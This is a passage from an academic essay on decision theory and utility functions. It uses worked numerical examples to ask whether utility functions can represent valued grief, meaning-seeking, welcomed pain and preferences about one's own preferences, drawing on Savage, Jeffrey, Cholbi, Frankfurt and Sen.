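Pairing each state with an outcome gives 3 × 3 = 9 acts. Only two of them are possible. Both give her an uneventful birth if there was no danger, and they differ in whether the baby survives if there was. The other seven include contradictions, such as relief at a narrow escape from a danger that never existed. (She might feel the same relief after a false alarm, but if it matters to her whether the danger was real, that is another outcome.)

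We cannot simply drop the impossible acts from the theorem, because they include the *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state and which Savage uses to compare outcomes. The mother's preference between the two possible acts shows only that she would rather have a narrow escape than lose her baby. Both acts end in an uneventful birth if there was no danger, so her preference between them cannot show whether she would rather have an uneventful birth than a narrow escape. She could easily tell us, but her ranking would then come from what she told us, not from her preferences among acts she could perform.

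Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* argues that menu labels cause the same trouble. Theorems like Savage's assume preferences over infinitely many options, but no human being has infinitely many preferences. Their defenders therefore require only that a person's actual preferences could be coherently extended to infinitely many options. Among those options, each outcome must appear in many different lotteries. If home (instead of Rome) can occur only when Rome was the alternative, most of those lotteries do not exist, so Maurice's preferences cannot be extended in this way.

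This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a utility function only summarises preferences. It matters less to those who think people really want some things more strongly than others, because they can treat the theorem as one of several ways to measure this. Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts, but it doesn't determine how to label the outcomes. Mamou works out that in Jeffrey's theory "home" must rank between "home, looking cowardly" and "home, not looking cowardly" if Maurice thinks both are possible. The theory leaves open which of the three propositions he was considering when he chose.

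### Liking, choosing and judging

Wedgwood also makes a more general argument against the Humean view. He calls it an internal critique because it starts from what Humeans themselves say about preference. They hold that a rational choice maximises expected utility, and that utility measures how strongly a person prefers things. Wedgwood asks what kind of mental state a preference could be if its strength can be measured this way.

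A preference might be a liking, but people can have conflicting likings without being irrational. Someone can enjoy a friend's company because the friend is witty and dislike it because the friend is callous. A widow may long for relief and be repelled by the thought of it, and neither feeling is her final ranking. A preference might instead be a choice, or a disposition to choose. It can then depend on which other options are available, and relabelling the options to reflect this leads back to outcomes that the theorems cannot use.

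The remaining possibility is that a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another. Here the difficulty is that people are often unsure. Suppose a widow thinks there is a 60% chance that refusing the pill is slightly better, by 1, and a 40% chance that taking it is much better, by 10. She thinks it more likely than not that refusing is better, but on average taking the pill comes out ahead by

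0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

If she is rational, she will be guided by this average and take the pill. Wedgwood accepts that such averages meet all the coherence conditions of expected utility theory. But they are expectations of how good the options are, so he concludes that goodness makes preference and utility redundant.

Wedgwood's target is a theory of what makes choices rational, and his conclusion still allows choices to be represented by utility functions. If the widow ranks her options by how good she expects them to be, numbers can represent her ranking. On Wedgwood's account, though, those numbers stand for her estimates of how good the options are, which could be wrong. Hausman's notion of a preference as a total ranking is supposed to differ from a value judgement, but Wedgwood cannot see how.

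### Meaning as a term in the function

Economists who take meaning seriously usually add a term for it to the utility function. Loewenstein (1999), in *Because It Is There*, used mountaineering to challenge the idea that people seek utility in pleasant consumption. Climbers are often cold, exhausted and afraid, and some die. He identified four motives that could make up for this: self-signalling, goal completion, mastery and meaning. *Self-signalling* is doing something to learn, or prove to oneself, what kind of person one is. A dangerous climb is good evidence of courage because it is hard to fake.

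The first three motives lead to different predictions. A climber who wants proof of her courage should value the climb less if a guide makes it safe. If she enjoys mastery, a difficult cliff near home may satisfy her just as well. If she wants to complete her goal, she should still want the summit when an easier route opens up. Meaning is harder to turn into a prediction, because almost anything about a climb could be meaningful to someone.

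Goal completion shows how much depends on the exact form of the term. Climbers often agree on a time at which they will turn back, wherever they are, and then keep climbing. Greenbook, a trade site for market researchers, summarises Loewenstein's account of this "summit fever", which he traces partly to people's dislike of departing from their plans. Suppose that getting home alive is worth 100 to a climber and dying 0, that the summit adds 20, and that pressing on gives her a 90% chance of reaching the summit and getting home and a 10% chance of dying. Pressing on scores

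0.9 × 120 = 108,

which beats the 100 for turning back. But she could have done this sum at base camp, and then she would have chosen a later time. A fixed bonus for the summit explains why she presses on, but not why she first planned to turn back. For that, the bonus has to grow as she gets closer. If the summit seemed worth only 5 at base camp, pressing on scored 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, and the plan made sense. This version predicts that climbers who are still far below the summit at the agreed time will turn back more readily.

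The summit may matter less than this suggests. Walton College's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains* summarises a study by Steven Kopp and colleagues, who interviewed climbers and observed them in person and online. The climbers' satisfaction came mainly from preparing, managing the danger and belonging to a climbing community, and only secondarily from reaching the top. The study is about what climbers find rewarding overall, so it does not show how much the summit is worth to a climber who can already see it.

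Few economists have followed Loewenstein. Cassar and Meier name only a handful of exceptions in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning* (2018), among them *The Economics of Meaning* (2004), which Loewenstein wrote with Niklas Karlsson and Jane McCafferty. Cassar and Meier sketch a model in which work itself is a source of meaning. In the simplest version of such a model, a worker's utility is

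wage + meaning − cost of effort.

If the modeller may choose the middle term after seeing which job she takes, the formula fits any choice, as with Maurice's menu labels. The formula becomes informative when meaning depends on something an employer can change. Suppose she will accept $18 an hour to write reports that someone reads, but wants $22 if the same reports go straight into the bin. Having readers is worth $4 an hour to her, so she should turn down an extra $3 an hour to write for the bin. A similar comparison could distinguish between two women who refuse an epidural. Whether an epidural was available should matter to a woman who wants to prove something to herself, but not to a woman who wants to feel the birth.

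### States that depend on goals

In the models discussed so far, someone first describes the world and then assigns values to the descriptions. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that a person's goals also determine the descriptions. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects under one concept because the objects serve the same purpose. For example, people call different objects cups because they can drink from them.

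In the theory of telic states, an *experience* is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A *telic state* (from the Greek *telos*, purpose) is a set of distributions that rank equally. Suppose you can walk to a park by six routes. If you only want to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one telic state and the rest form another.

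A utility function over telic states can represent any ranking that some utility function can represent. Each state gets one number, and the person is by definition indifferent between any two members of the same state, so telic states always pass the earlier test for observed states. But a ranking that had no utility function to begin with still has none, and a modeller who works out the states from the person's choices learns nothing new by adding the numbers. Unlike Maurice's labels, which split outcomes, telic states merge them. Baccelli and Mongin remark that defenders of redescription never seem to have considered merging.

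Merging has its own problems. Amir and colleagues allow for people who cannot notice small differences by treating two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than ε. If ε is 0.05 and three plans have chances of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, the middle plan is equivalent to each of the others, but those two differ by 0.08 and are not equivalent to each other. As with the settings on Quinn's device, no division of the three plans into states fits these comparisons. Also, because an experience contains only what a person does and observes, a cousin's sincere grief and a perfect imitation of it always belong to the same state, however much the difference matters to the widow.

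The theory could still supply evidence other than the choices themselves, which relabelling lacks. Amir and colleagues predict that the brain represents the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the person prefers one of them. They call their predictions about the brain speculative, but if this one holds, a researcher might be able to tell, before a woman chooses between a birth she would feel as an achievement and one she would endure, whether she regards them as different outcomes.

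## Valuing grief: a pain people want to feel

A widow can refuse a pill for her grief without liking pain. She wants to feel this way only because her husband is dead. If she wept and slept badly while he was alive and well, she would presumably take whatever her doctor offered.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi (2022), in *Why We Should Be Glad for Grief*, describes a *paradox of grief*, in which grief is bad in itself because it hurts, yet can be good for the person who grieves. Cholbi's earlier paper, *Finding the Good in Grief* (2017), begins with Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who feels nothing when his mother dies. The prosecutor uses this against him at his murder trial. Cholbi pities Meursault rather than envying him, even though grief can cause insomnia, chest pains and occasionally death.

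Cholbi quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who grants that you would rather not have lost the person you love, but doubts that, having lost them, you would prefer to feel no grief. Kagan adds that it seems better *for you* to be pained by the loss. These claims are separate, because someone might prefer to grieve out of loyalty even if it did her no good.

### Four outcomes

Her preferences are easy to put into numbers. The following ones are invented:

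| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband is alive | 10 | 4 |
| Her husband is dead | −6 | −3 |

The pain in the top row, which might come from an illness that happens to feel exactly like grief, lowers the value from 10 to 4. In the bottom row the same pain raises the value from −6 to −3. She would still much rather have her husband alive, whatever she felt, since both values in the top row are higher than either value in the bottom row.

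As with the promise of a brass band, no additive function fits this table, because her ranking of pain against no pain depends on whether her husband is alive. The four numbers are still a utility function, since the outcomes she prefers have higher numbers, but pain doesn't have a fixed value in it. An observer who assumed it did might see her take aspirin for a headache and conclude that she would also take the grief pill.

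A single formula gives all four numbers. Let D be 1 if her husband is dead and 0 if he is alive, and let P be 1 if she is in pain and 0 if she is not. Then

u = 10 − 16D − 6P + 9DP.

Without the last term, the function would be additive, and grieving for her husband would score −12. The last term adds 9 when he is dead and she is in pain, which raises the score to −3.

Philosophers disagree about why pain should be worth more to her when he is dead. They can agree on all four numbers and still differ about a fifth outcome, in which a pill removes the pain of grief but keeps every benefit of grieving. Menand's pill leaves love and memory intact but might take away something else that grief provides.

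### Pain as the price of something good

The simplest answer is that the pain of grief is as bad as any other pain, but grieving brings something that makes up for it. People put up with a painful injection, for example, because it protects them from disease. On this reading, the formula subtracts 6 for the widow's pain in either row and adds 9 for whatever grieving brings. The improved pill would remove the pain and leave the rest, raising her score from −6 + 9 = 3 to 9, so she should take it.

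Cholbi rejects this answer for three reasons. First, it is incomplete until someone says what benefit makes the pain worth enduring. Second, it implies that, other things being equal, a grief is better the less it hurts. Cholbi imagines two siblings who had similar relationships with their father, and finds it far from obvious that the one who feels less pain after his death is better off. Third, it implies that the best grief would be painless, and he doubts that this would count as grief.

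Cholbi's third reason is that some mourners seem drawn to the pain, whereas people having an injection do not seek out its pain. When a close friend died, Augustine, the fourth-century Christian philosopher, hated every place because his friend was not there, yet kept looking for him everywhere. "I had no delight but in tears," he wrote in his *Confessions*. Cholbi denies that Augustine was a masochist, because masochists take pleasure in pain and nothing in the passage suggests that he enjoyed the search.

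Timmerman (2022), in *Grief's Badness and the Paradox of Grief*, leans towards the view that pain is bad for the person grieving, but does not claim to prove it. In defence of this view, we may hesitate to call the sibling who hurts less better off because, in real families, the one who hurts less has often loved less. If both siblings loved their father equally and learned equally from losing him, but one of them also had chest pains, hardly anyone would say that the chest pains improved her grief. Augustine's behaviour is harder to explain away because, although he may have been looking for his friend and finding pain, he says that the tears themselves delighted him.

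### Pain as a part of something good

Cholbi's own answer starts from distance running. When he was younger, he ran about thirty miles a week and came to look forward to the exhaustion. It still felt bad, and he would have avoided the same sensation anywhere else. But painless runs left him unsatisfied, because the pain was part of testing what his body could do. He suspects that some weightlifters, firewalkers, eaters of hot chillies and women in labour feel the same way.

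He compares such pains to Juliet's suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. The suicide is a terrible event, but cutting it would make a different play, rather than the same play with one less bad thing in it. Philosophers call this kind of whole an *organic unity* because its value may differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

Cholbi argues that explaining an attitude does not show it to be mistaken, so a biological explanation of runners' approval would not show that they approve of something bad. Biology also explains how people see shapes, and people are usually right about shapes.

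If Cholbi is right about grief, grieving, pain included, is worth 3 more to the widow than feeling nothing, and the −6 and the 9 in the formula are only a way of writing that 3 as a sum. So the formula cannot predict what she would think of the improved pill, because grieving without pain would be a different activity with its own value. To find that value, one would have to ask her about the pill itself.

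### Self-knowledge

Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, argues that grieving is worthwhile because it is an unusually good opportunity for self-knowledge. People grieve for those on whom they have built their hopes for their own lives. Cholbi (2021), in *Grief*, includes public figures they have never met. A death forces the survivor to work out how the relationship can continue when the other person can no longer act, answer or forgive, and in doing so she learns what she cares about.

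Cholbi gives the example of someone who became a doctor to imitate a parent. When the parent dies, she may realise that she chose medicine to win an approval she can no longer get, or conclude that it was a good choice made for a poor reason. Her emotions are her evidence, since anger shows her what she thinks is under threat and sadness shows her which losses matter most. Pain alone is not enough, because a person can feel the distress of grief while keeping her attention off the changed relationship, perhaps by distracting herself. Cholbi calls this *quasi-grief*. Her pain would count as grief in the table above, so the table needs another column if the widow cares about the difference.

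Timmerman denies that grief always changes a person's *practical identity*, the description under which she values herself and sees reasons to act. Cholbi concedes that people can grieve without learning anything and that a divorce can teach similar lessons. He also leaves it to another occasion to show that self-knowledge is good. But he resists the charge that his account makes grief self-absorbed, arguing that a widow cannot examine her relationship with her husband without thinking about him.

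A further difficulty is that what is good for the widow may not be what she prefers. She may want to grieve for her husband's sake and have no interest in learning about herself. Cholbi says that people often grieve without knowing what their grieving is for, much as a sports fan watches a match without thinking about why. This is a fair defence of a claim about well-being, but a utility function represents what she cares about, so self-knowledge belongs in it only if she wants it.

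Even a widow who wants self-knowledge has little reason to refuse a pill that supplies it without pain. If self-knowledge is worth 3 to her and the pain makes no difference, she scores −6 + 3 = −3 with or without the pill, so she is indifferent. If she minds the pain at all, she should take the pill. She has a reason to refuse only if she also cares about how she comes to know herself, like the people in Velleman's example who would not accept the same lessons from an encyclopedia.

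### Pain as the right response

Another answer is that pain is how a loving person should feel about such a loss. This is the most natural reading of Kagan's remark. Cholbi comes close to it when he says that grief *should* be intensely painful for someone who has lost a spouse of fifty years.

A utility function can represent this answer by giving a number to the match between feeling and situation. Let M be 1 if the widow is in pain and her husband is dead, or if she is not in pain and he is alive. Otherwise M is 0. Then

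u = 5.5 − 11.5D − 1.5P + 4.5M

gives the same four numbers as before. For example, grieving for her husband scores 5.5 − 11.5 − 1.5 + 4.5 = −3. The pain now costs her only 1.5, and the match is worth 4.5. Feeling nothing saves the 1.5 but loses the match, so it comes to −6.

Someone with these values has no use for the improved pill. For her, the benefit of grieving is being pained by her husband's death, so any pill that removed the pain would also remove the benefit. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, whom Cholbi quotes, has a related fear that real drugs that make bereavement as painless as possible would deprive people of a valuable experience.

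If pain is the right response to her husband's death, it is unclear why she may ever stop feeling it, since the loss will be the same in ten years as it is today. The required amount of pain could shrink with time, but this would need a justification that the loss itself does not provide.

A related answer treats grief as part of love. C.S. Lewis, mourning his wife, wrote that bereavement follows marriage as marriage follows courtship, "not the interruption of the dance but the next figure". A widow who thinks this way might deny that Menand's pill is possible. If the pain is part of how she loves a husband who has died, no pill can remove the pain and keep the love. She would then be ranking an outcome she believes is impossible, as happens with some of the acts in Savage's theorem. One objection is that many people stop hurting and go on loving. Cholbi agrees that attachment can outlast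 the pain, and thinks grief is healthiest when it does.

### Better not to grieve

The Stoics would have taken the pill. *Michael Cholbi on Grief, Identity Crisis, and What We Learn from Loss* (Maden, 2025) relates Cholbi's suggestion that Greek and Roman philosophers said little about grief partly because it embarrassed them, since they generally championed reason over emotion. The Stoic Seneca compared a mourner to a man who has lost his only tunic to a robber and stands crying over it when he should be looking for something to keep him warm.

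A widow who agreed with Seneca might give these numbers:

| | No pain | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband is alive | 10 | 4 |
| Her husband is dead | −6 | −12 |

Pain now lowers utility by 6 in both rows, so the additive function 10 − 16D − 6P is enough to represent her preferences. Either pill would raise her utility from −12 to −6. Greenberg, who would take Menand's pill, may have had preferences like these.

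Cholbi finds Seneca's comparison of a lost friend to a lost tunic chilling, because a friend, unlike a tunic, cannot be replaced. He is right about the difference, but it does not completely answer Seneca, because weeping will not bring back either one.

Some modern philosophers also regard grief as irrational. *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object* discusses one of them, Gustafson, who analyses grief as a combination of beliefs and desires, including the belief that the person is dead. If the widow believes this and also wants her husband to be alive, she knows that nothing can satisfy her desire. Whether or not this is irrational, a utility function can represent it. The table gives 10 to an outcome she can no longer have, and this doesn't affect her ranking of the other outcomes.

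### How soon people recover

Most bereaved people feel better sooner than they expected to. Cholbi cites a summary of research by the psychologist George Bonanno, according to which the pain of grief tends to fade within months rather than years, and most people quickly return to the level of well-being they had before the death. However, a person can report her old level of well-being and still miss her husband every day.

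How much pain a widow would endure by refusing a pill that ends grief depends on how long her grief would otherwise last. If she would feel better in a few months anyway, the pill saves her a few months of pain. But people tend to overestimate how long they will grieve, so in the first week she may think she is choosing between the pill and years of misery. If she takes it for that reason, her choice makes her seem to mind the pain more than she does.

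In 2007 the philosopher Dan Moller argued that such a quick recovery is regrettable because it "deprives us of insight into our own condition", even though it does not show that people never cared about those they lost. People perceive value partly through their emotions, he says, so a widow who no longer feels her loss no longer perceives how much her husband mattered.

Cholbi broadly accepts this conclusion, but for a different reason. Grief is unlike a momentary perception because it contains many emotions and lasts for months. Wittgenstein noticed that we can say someone felt intense pain for a moment, but it is odd to say the same of grief. Cholbi judges grief by whether the whole process led to self-knowledge. He sees no regular connection between how much someone suffers and how much she learns. A widow whose marriage was open and mature may need only to miss her husband, while someone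 with a more troubled marriage may struggle for a long time and understand little. He thinks recovery is regrettable only if someone stops grieving before learning anything from it.

The two views can rank the same histories differently. One woman might grieve for three months and come to understand what her marriage meant to her, while another grieves for two years and learns nothing. The first has more to regret by Moller's standard, because she stopped feeling the loss sooner, but only the second has anything to regret by Cholbi's.

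Moller's standard could be written as a sum over time, with a lower number for every month in which the widow's feelings no longer reflect what she has lost. Each month's description has to include the death, but it can leave out how she felt the month before. Cholbi's standard requires more information about the past. The value of a calm month depends on whether the grief before it taught her something, so the state must record what she has learned.

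### Pains that people welcome

Grief is one of many pains that people want. In *The badness of pain*, Bradford (2020) asks how a theory of why pain is bad should treat pains that people enjoy, which she calls "hurts so good" experiences. Some are bodily, like a plunge into a freezing lake, and others are emotional, like the sorrow people seek in a tragic novel. In her view, people often enjoy the unpleasantness itself, as when someone who loves spicy food is disappointed that it doesn't burn.

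One might try to value these experiences by subtraction, as enjoyment minus pain. Bradford's counterexample is a deep tissue massage that lasts an hour and hurts more and more, while the person enjoys it to the same degree throughout. Let the enjoyment be worth 10 at every point, and let the pain rise from 1 to 6. Subtraction gives

10 − 1 = 9 at the start and 10 − 6 = 4 at the end,

so the massage gets steadily worse for her. Bradford thinks that this is the wrong result. If the enjoyment is steady, the value should be steady too.

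Bradford therefore proposes that pain is bad because of how it feels, but that it is not bad when the person welcomes it. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, adopts most of this proposal but holds that a positive attitude both cancels the badness and makes the experience good.

Hawkins objects to the seemingly simpler view that pain is bad only because people dislike it. She argues that newborn babies probably cannot form the required attitudes, though their pain is surely bad for them. She also discusses *pain asymbolia*, a rare neurological condition in which patients can say exactly where a needle is pricking them and whether it feels sharp or dull, but remain calm or even laugh. Hawkins thinks these patients feel the sensation without its usual unpleasantness, so there is nothing bad for an attitude to cancel.

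Hawkins writes only about bodily pain. She holds that nothing can be bad for someone who has the right kind of positive attitude towards it, or good for someone who has the right kind of negative attitude. If we apply this rule to grief, a widow who values her grief in the right way loses nothing by refusing the pill, because her attitude keeps the pain from being bad for her. But many widows presumably value their grief and also hate how it feels. If a widow has both attitudes, and both are of the right kind, her grief is neither good nor bad for her.

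Grief is also a harder case than chillies or massages because it can be severe and last for months, while they hurt only mildly or briefly. Hawkins points out that philosophers who think pain is bad regardless of anyone's attitude will not accept that welcoming extreme, prolonged pain could cancel its badness. They could set a limit above which pain is always bad, but it is hard to see why welcomed pain just below that limit would be harmless.

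In *Passé Pains*, Bramble objects to Bradford that if a pain is bad before a person welcomes it, then welcoming it looks like a mistake, and it would be odd if a mistake could stop the pain from being bad. He thinks people stop minding certain pains because those pains have already stopped being bad for them, which happens when a pain is "just more of the same". Strictly speaking, he argues, a person is harmed by her life containing some pain of a given kind, so ten identical toothaches are no worse in themselves than one, although they may have worse effects, such as despair at the tenth. On this view, too, the value of a life is not a sum over its moments.

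In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane notes that "pain" can refer to a sensation, which he assumes is neutral in itself, or to *suffering*, the state of having that sensation and disliking it. The sensation and the dislike can occur separately. Some patients who have had a frontal lobotomy report the sensation but do not seem to dislike it. A patient with a different brain injury had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between fingertips and shoulder and wanted to avoid it, but could not describe it any further. Kahane concludes that dislike is something a person feels, and that suffering is bad because of how it feels.

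This makes Kahane an *objectivist* about pain. He thinks a person has a reason to want her suffering to end that does not come from her desires, and that a further desire for the suffering to continue is irrational. If suffering were bad only because she wanted it to stop, a desire for it to continue would count in the same way as her desire for it to stop. Kahane is considering suffering by itself, so a widow might still have a good reason to put up with it. His view fits most naturally with the answer that the pain of grief is a drawback, and it would lead her to accept the improved pill.

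### What is good for her and what she prefers

Bradford, Hawkins, Bramble and Kahane disagree about whether wanted pain is bad for the person who wants it, but none of their answers determines whether a utility function can represent her preferences. One can ask the massage customer whether she would like lighter pressure for the last ten minutes. Her utility function is level for the whole hour if she is indifferent, but it may fall towards the end if she says yes, even if Bradford is right that the massage is equally good for her throughout.

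Likewise, someone could accept Bramble's theory and still pay to avoid a tenth toothache. Her utility function would include all ten toothaches, even though only one would count toward his measure of how well her life went.

Kahane holds that the badness of someone's suffering cannot change unless her total experience changes. If he is right, a function of her experience could represent how bad her suffering is. But such a function could not represent a widow's preference to grieve for a husband who loved her rather than for one who convincingly pretended to, because the two griefs feel the same.

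A person can also prefer something that does her no good. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, argues that an attitude makes something good for a person only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it. His example is Eva, whose parents always told her it was better to walk through the park than through the city. She values her walks through the park and believes they are good for her, but takes no pleasure in them. Pallies thinks she would lose no well-being if she gradually stopped valuing them. A utility function for Eva still has to rank the park above the city as long as she prefers it.

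A widow might value grieving the way Eva values the park, because her family taught her that a good wife mourns. More often, grief probably mixes pleasure and pain. Pallies says Romeo's longing for Juliet is painful when he thinks of her absence and pleasant when he thinks of being with her. Similarly, a widow's memories of her husband may please her even while his absence hurts. On Pallies's view, these pleasures and pains help determine how well off she is. They enter her utility function only to the extent that she cares about them.

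Bramble warns that when people welcome grief, loneliness or guilt, it is often a sign that the feeling is so bad that they cannot cope with it. One widow might refuse a pill that would end her grief because the grief expresses her love, while another might refuse it because she is too overwhelmed to imagine feeling any other way. Both may assign a utility of −3 to grieving and −6 to feeling nothing. Their doctor could predict both refusals from this utility function, but could not use it to work out which widow needed treatment.

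## Including preferences about one's own preferences

Suppose a daughter feels nothing when her father dies, but wishes she could grieve. Meursault, in Camus's *The Stranger*, seems untroubled by a similar indifference to his mother's death. On the Saturday after the funeral, the daughter's brother will sort through their father's letters. She would rather go to the cinema than help him, but wishes she preferred to help.

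The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such wishes a philosophical topic in 1971. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as see a film. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a particular desire. Grieving for someone involves wanting them back, so a wish to grieve is partly a second-order desire. Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. He also imagined a doctor who wants to feel such a craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. The daughter's wish about the letters is like the addict's, because she wants a different desire to determine what she does on Saturday. Her wish to want her father back is closer to the doctor's, since she can't act on the desire she wishes for.

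Frankfurt (2005) later described how people notice what they feel and then approve or disapprove of it. He thought this inner division threatens their well-being because it impairs their "capacity for untroubled spontaneity". For example, a daughter who keeps checking herself for signs of grief may find it harder to grieve.

The philosopher Adrian Piper quotes Frankfurt's caveat that second-order desires do not necessarily express a moral stance. The daughter, for example, might want to grieve only because her relatives are watching. Charles Taylor, writing a few years after Frankfurt's first paper, thought the more important distinction was between two ways of judging desires. In *strong evaluation*, a person judges a desire as worthy or unworthy, and not only as stronger or weaker than another. Someone who puts off lunch to swim first has nothing against her hunger and would do both at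 once if she could, whereas someone who refuses to act out of spite thinks spite is beneath her. If the daughter merely wants time for both the film and the letters, her brother can solve the problem by moving the sorting to Sunday, but that won't help if she thinks her indifference is unworthy of a daughter.

A utility function can accommodate judgements of this kind. Suppose she notices that she is pleased to inherit her father's flat, and finds the pleasure contemptible. The function can give that pleasure zero or negative value, however intense it is. If no amount of unworthy pleasure could make up for the smallest loss of something worthy, her ranking is lexical, like that of the mourner who put meaning before comfort. A utility function may fail to represent such a ranking, but only if she distinguishes infinitely many grades of worth.

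### Making preferences part of the outcome

Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which people rank propositions, can represent second-order preferences without modification, because "I prefer the cinema" is also a proposition. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) credits Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) with the first formal illustration of such preferences. Jeffrey described a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to prefer abstaining.

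The daughter's case has the same form. Suppose these are the desirabilities of her four possible Saturdays:

| | She sorts the letters | She goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| She would rather sort the letters | 10 | 3 |
| She would rather go to the cinema | 2 | 4 |

Sorting the letters reluctantly is a chore, while sorting them because she wants to would be the best Saturday she could have. Suppose also that people in her position do what they would rather do 90% of the time. The desirability of each preference is then the average of its row:

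Des(she would rather sort) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3

Des(she would rather go to the cinema) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8.

So she prefers to prefer the letters, yet she also prefers the cinema. If she is 99% sure that she would rather see the film, averaging each column gives 4.0 for the cinema and 2.7 for the letters. The same function produces both rankings without conflict, because the first compares rows and the second compares columns.

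In this example she must have some doubt about her own preference, because Jeffrey's formula gives no desirability to a proposition with zero probability, but the doubt must be small. If she were only 95% sure, sorting the letters would score 4.6 and beat the cinema, because sorting them would be good news about how much she cares. The formula would then rank the letters first even though she is almost certain that she ranks them second. This is the same confusion of evidence with causes, now involving her beliefs about herself.

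The daughter's wish depends on the difference between the two rows. Suppose she cared only about what she did, so that sorting was worth 2 and the cinema 4 whichever she preferred. Preferring the letters would then score 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, and preferring the cinema would still score 3.8, so she would approve of the preference she already has. The same is true of anyone who values preferences only for the actions they lead to, provided she is more likely than not to act on them. Jeffrey's smoker must therefore care about something besides smoking and abstaining. Perhaps the smoker ranks abstaining without a craving first, smoking second, and abstaining with a craving last.

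Jeffrey's theory can also describe what happens if the daughter discovers that she does want to sort the letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey modelled such a change in 1977 by keeping a person's values for complete possible worlds fixed and updating only her beliefs. The top row then applies, and sorting beats the cinema by 10 to 3. But grief might change the daughter so deeply that she no longer agreed with the numbers in the table. One function would then describe her before the change and another after it.

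The daughter may also care how she comes to grieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like useless accessories so that he can sell them better. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers why he came to like them, so he does not act on the liking, and Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. A pill that made the daughter weep for her father might disappoint her for the same reason. To represent this, the table needs separate rows for a preference she came by naturally and one she got from a pill.

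### Ranking whole rankings

Sen reached higher-order preferences by a different route. Harsanyi had given each person two rankings, one personal and one ethical. Sen objected that this gives no basis for choosing when the two disagree (*Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). Economists usually avoid this problem by using one ranking for everything, including a person's interests, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thought a person with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

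In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen separates *sympathy*, which makes another person's suffering unpleasant for you, from *commitment*, which can lead you to help even if you would feel no better for it. The daughter feels too little sympathy to sort the letters, but commitment could still lead her to do it. To describe moral judgements like hers, Sen proposes a *metaranking*, a ranking of preference rankings.

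Suppose she can also spend Saturday visiting her father's sister. Three ways of ranking her options are:

- **Her own:** cinema, aunt, letters
- **A dutiful daughter's:** aunt, letters, cinema
- **A grieving daughter's:** letters, aunt, cinema

Her metaranking puts the grieving daughter's ranking first, the dutiful daughter's second and her own last. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent it.

Ji shows how to calculate such numbers from an *ideal* utility function over the options themselves. Let the letters be worth 3, the aunt 1 and the cinema 0 by her ideals. For each pair of options, take the ideal value of whichever one a given ranking places higher, and add up the three values:

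| Ranking | Letters or aunt | Letters or cinema | Aunt or cinema | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grieving daughter's | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Dutiful daughter's | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Her own | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If this formula fits, the metaranking adds little to the ideal ranking. The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén had a related idea, which Ji discusses. Suppose a patient will lose the ability to tell either water from petrol or orange juice from grape juice, and can choose which. Halldén thought he should keep the preference for water over petrol, because the difference in value between them is much larger. On this view, a preference is worth as much as the difference in value between the options it ranks.

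Some metarankings do not fit Ji's formula. The daughter might think that a good daughter puts the letters above the aunt, but that someone who puts the cinema first anyway should at least put a living aunt above old letters. She would then prefer "letters, aunt, cinema" to "aunt, letters, cinema", and "cinema, aunt, letters" to "cinema, letters, aunt". The first preference requires the letters to have a higher ideal value than the aunt, and the second requires the opposite. A utility function over rankings still exists, because one can number the six strict rankings of the three options from 6 for the most preferred down to 1 for the least.

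Even so, Sen's structure contains two separate functions, one for Saturdays and one for rankings. Neither determines whether the daughter would rather have a grieving daughter's ranking and go to the cinema, or keep her own ranking and sort the letters. To combine the functions, she would have to rank all 18 pairs of a ranking and a Saturday. If she can do so consistently, a single utility function represents her preferences over the pairs, and Sen's example becomes a larger version of Jeffrey's table. Otherwise, those preferences are incomplete, and no utility function represents them.

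### What her choices reveal

Choices are harder to interpret when a person has two rankings of the same options. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) gives each person a self-centred ranking and a reasoned one. When someone chooses one option over another, at least one of their rankings favours the chosen option and neither favours the rejected one, but an observer cannot tell which ranking led to the choice. Silva-Leander suggests treating both explanations as equally likely when there is no further evidence.

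This inference assumes that someone whose rankings conflict will take both options. The daughter can't be in the cinema and at her brother's table on the same afternoon, so whatever she does may go against one of her rankings. Silva-Leander also defines reasoned rankings as ones that members of a group share. This definition suits Sen's concern with morality, but a wish to grieve can be entirely private.

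Ji proposes looking at how people react when their options change. In Ji's model, the utility of choosing *x* from a menu A is

U(x, A) = u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A)),

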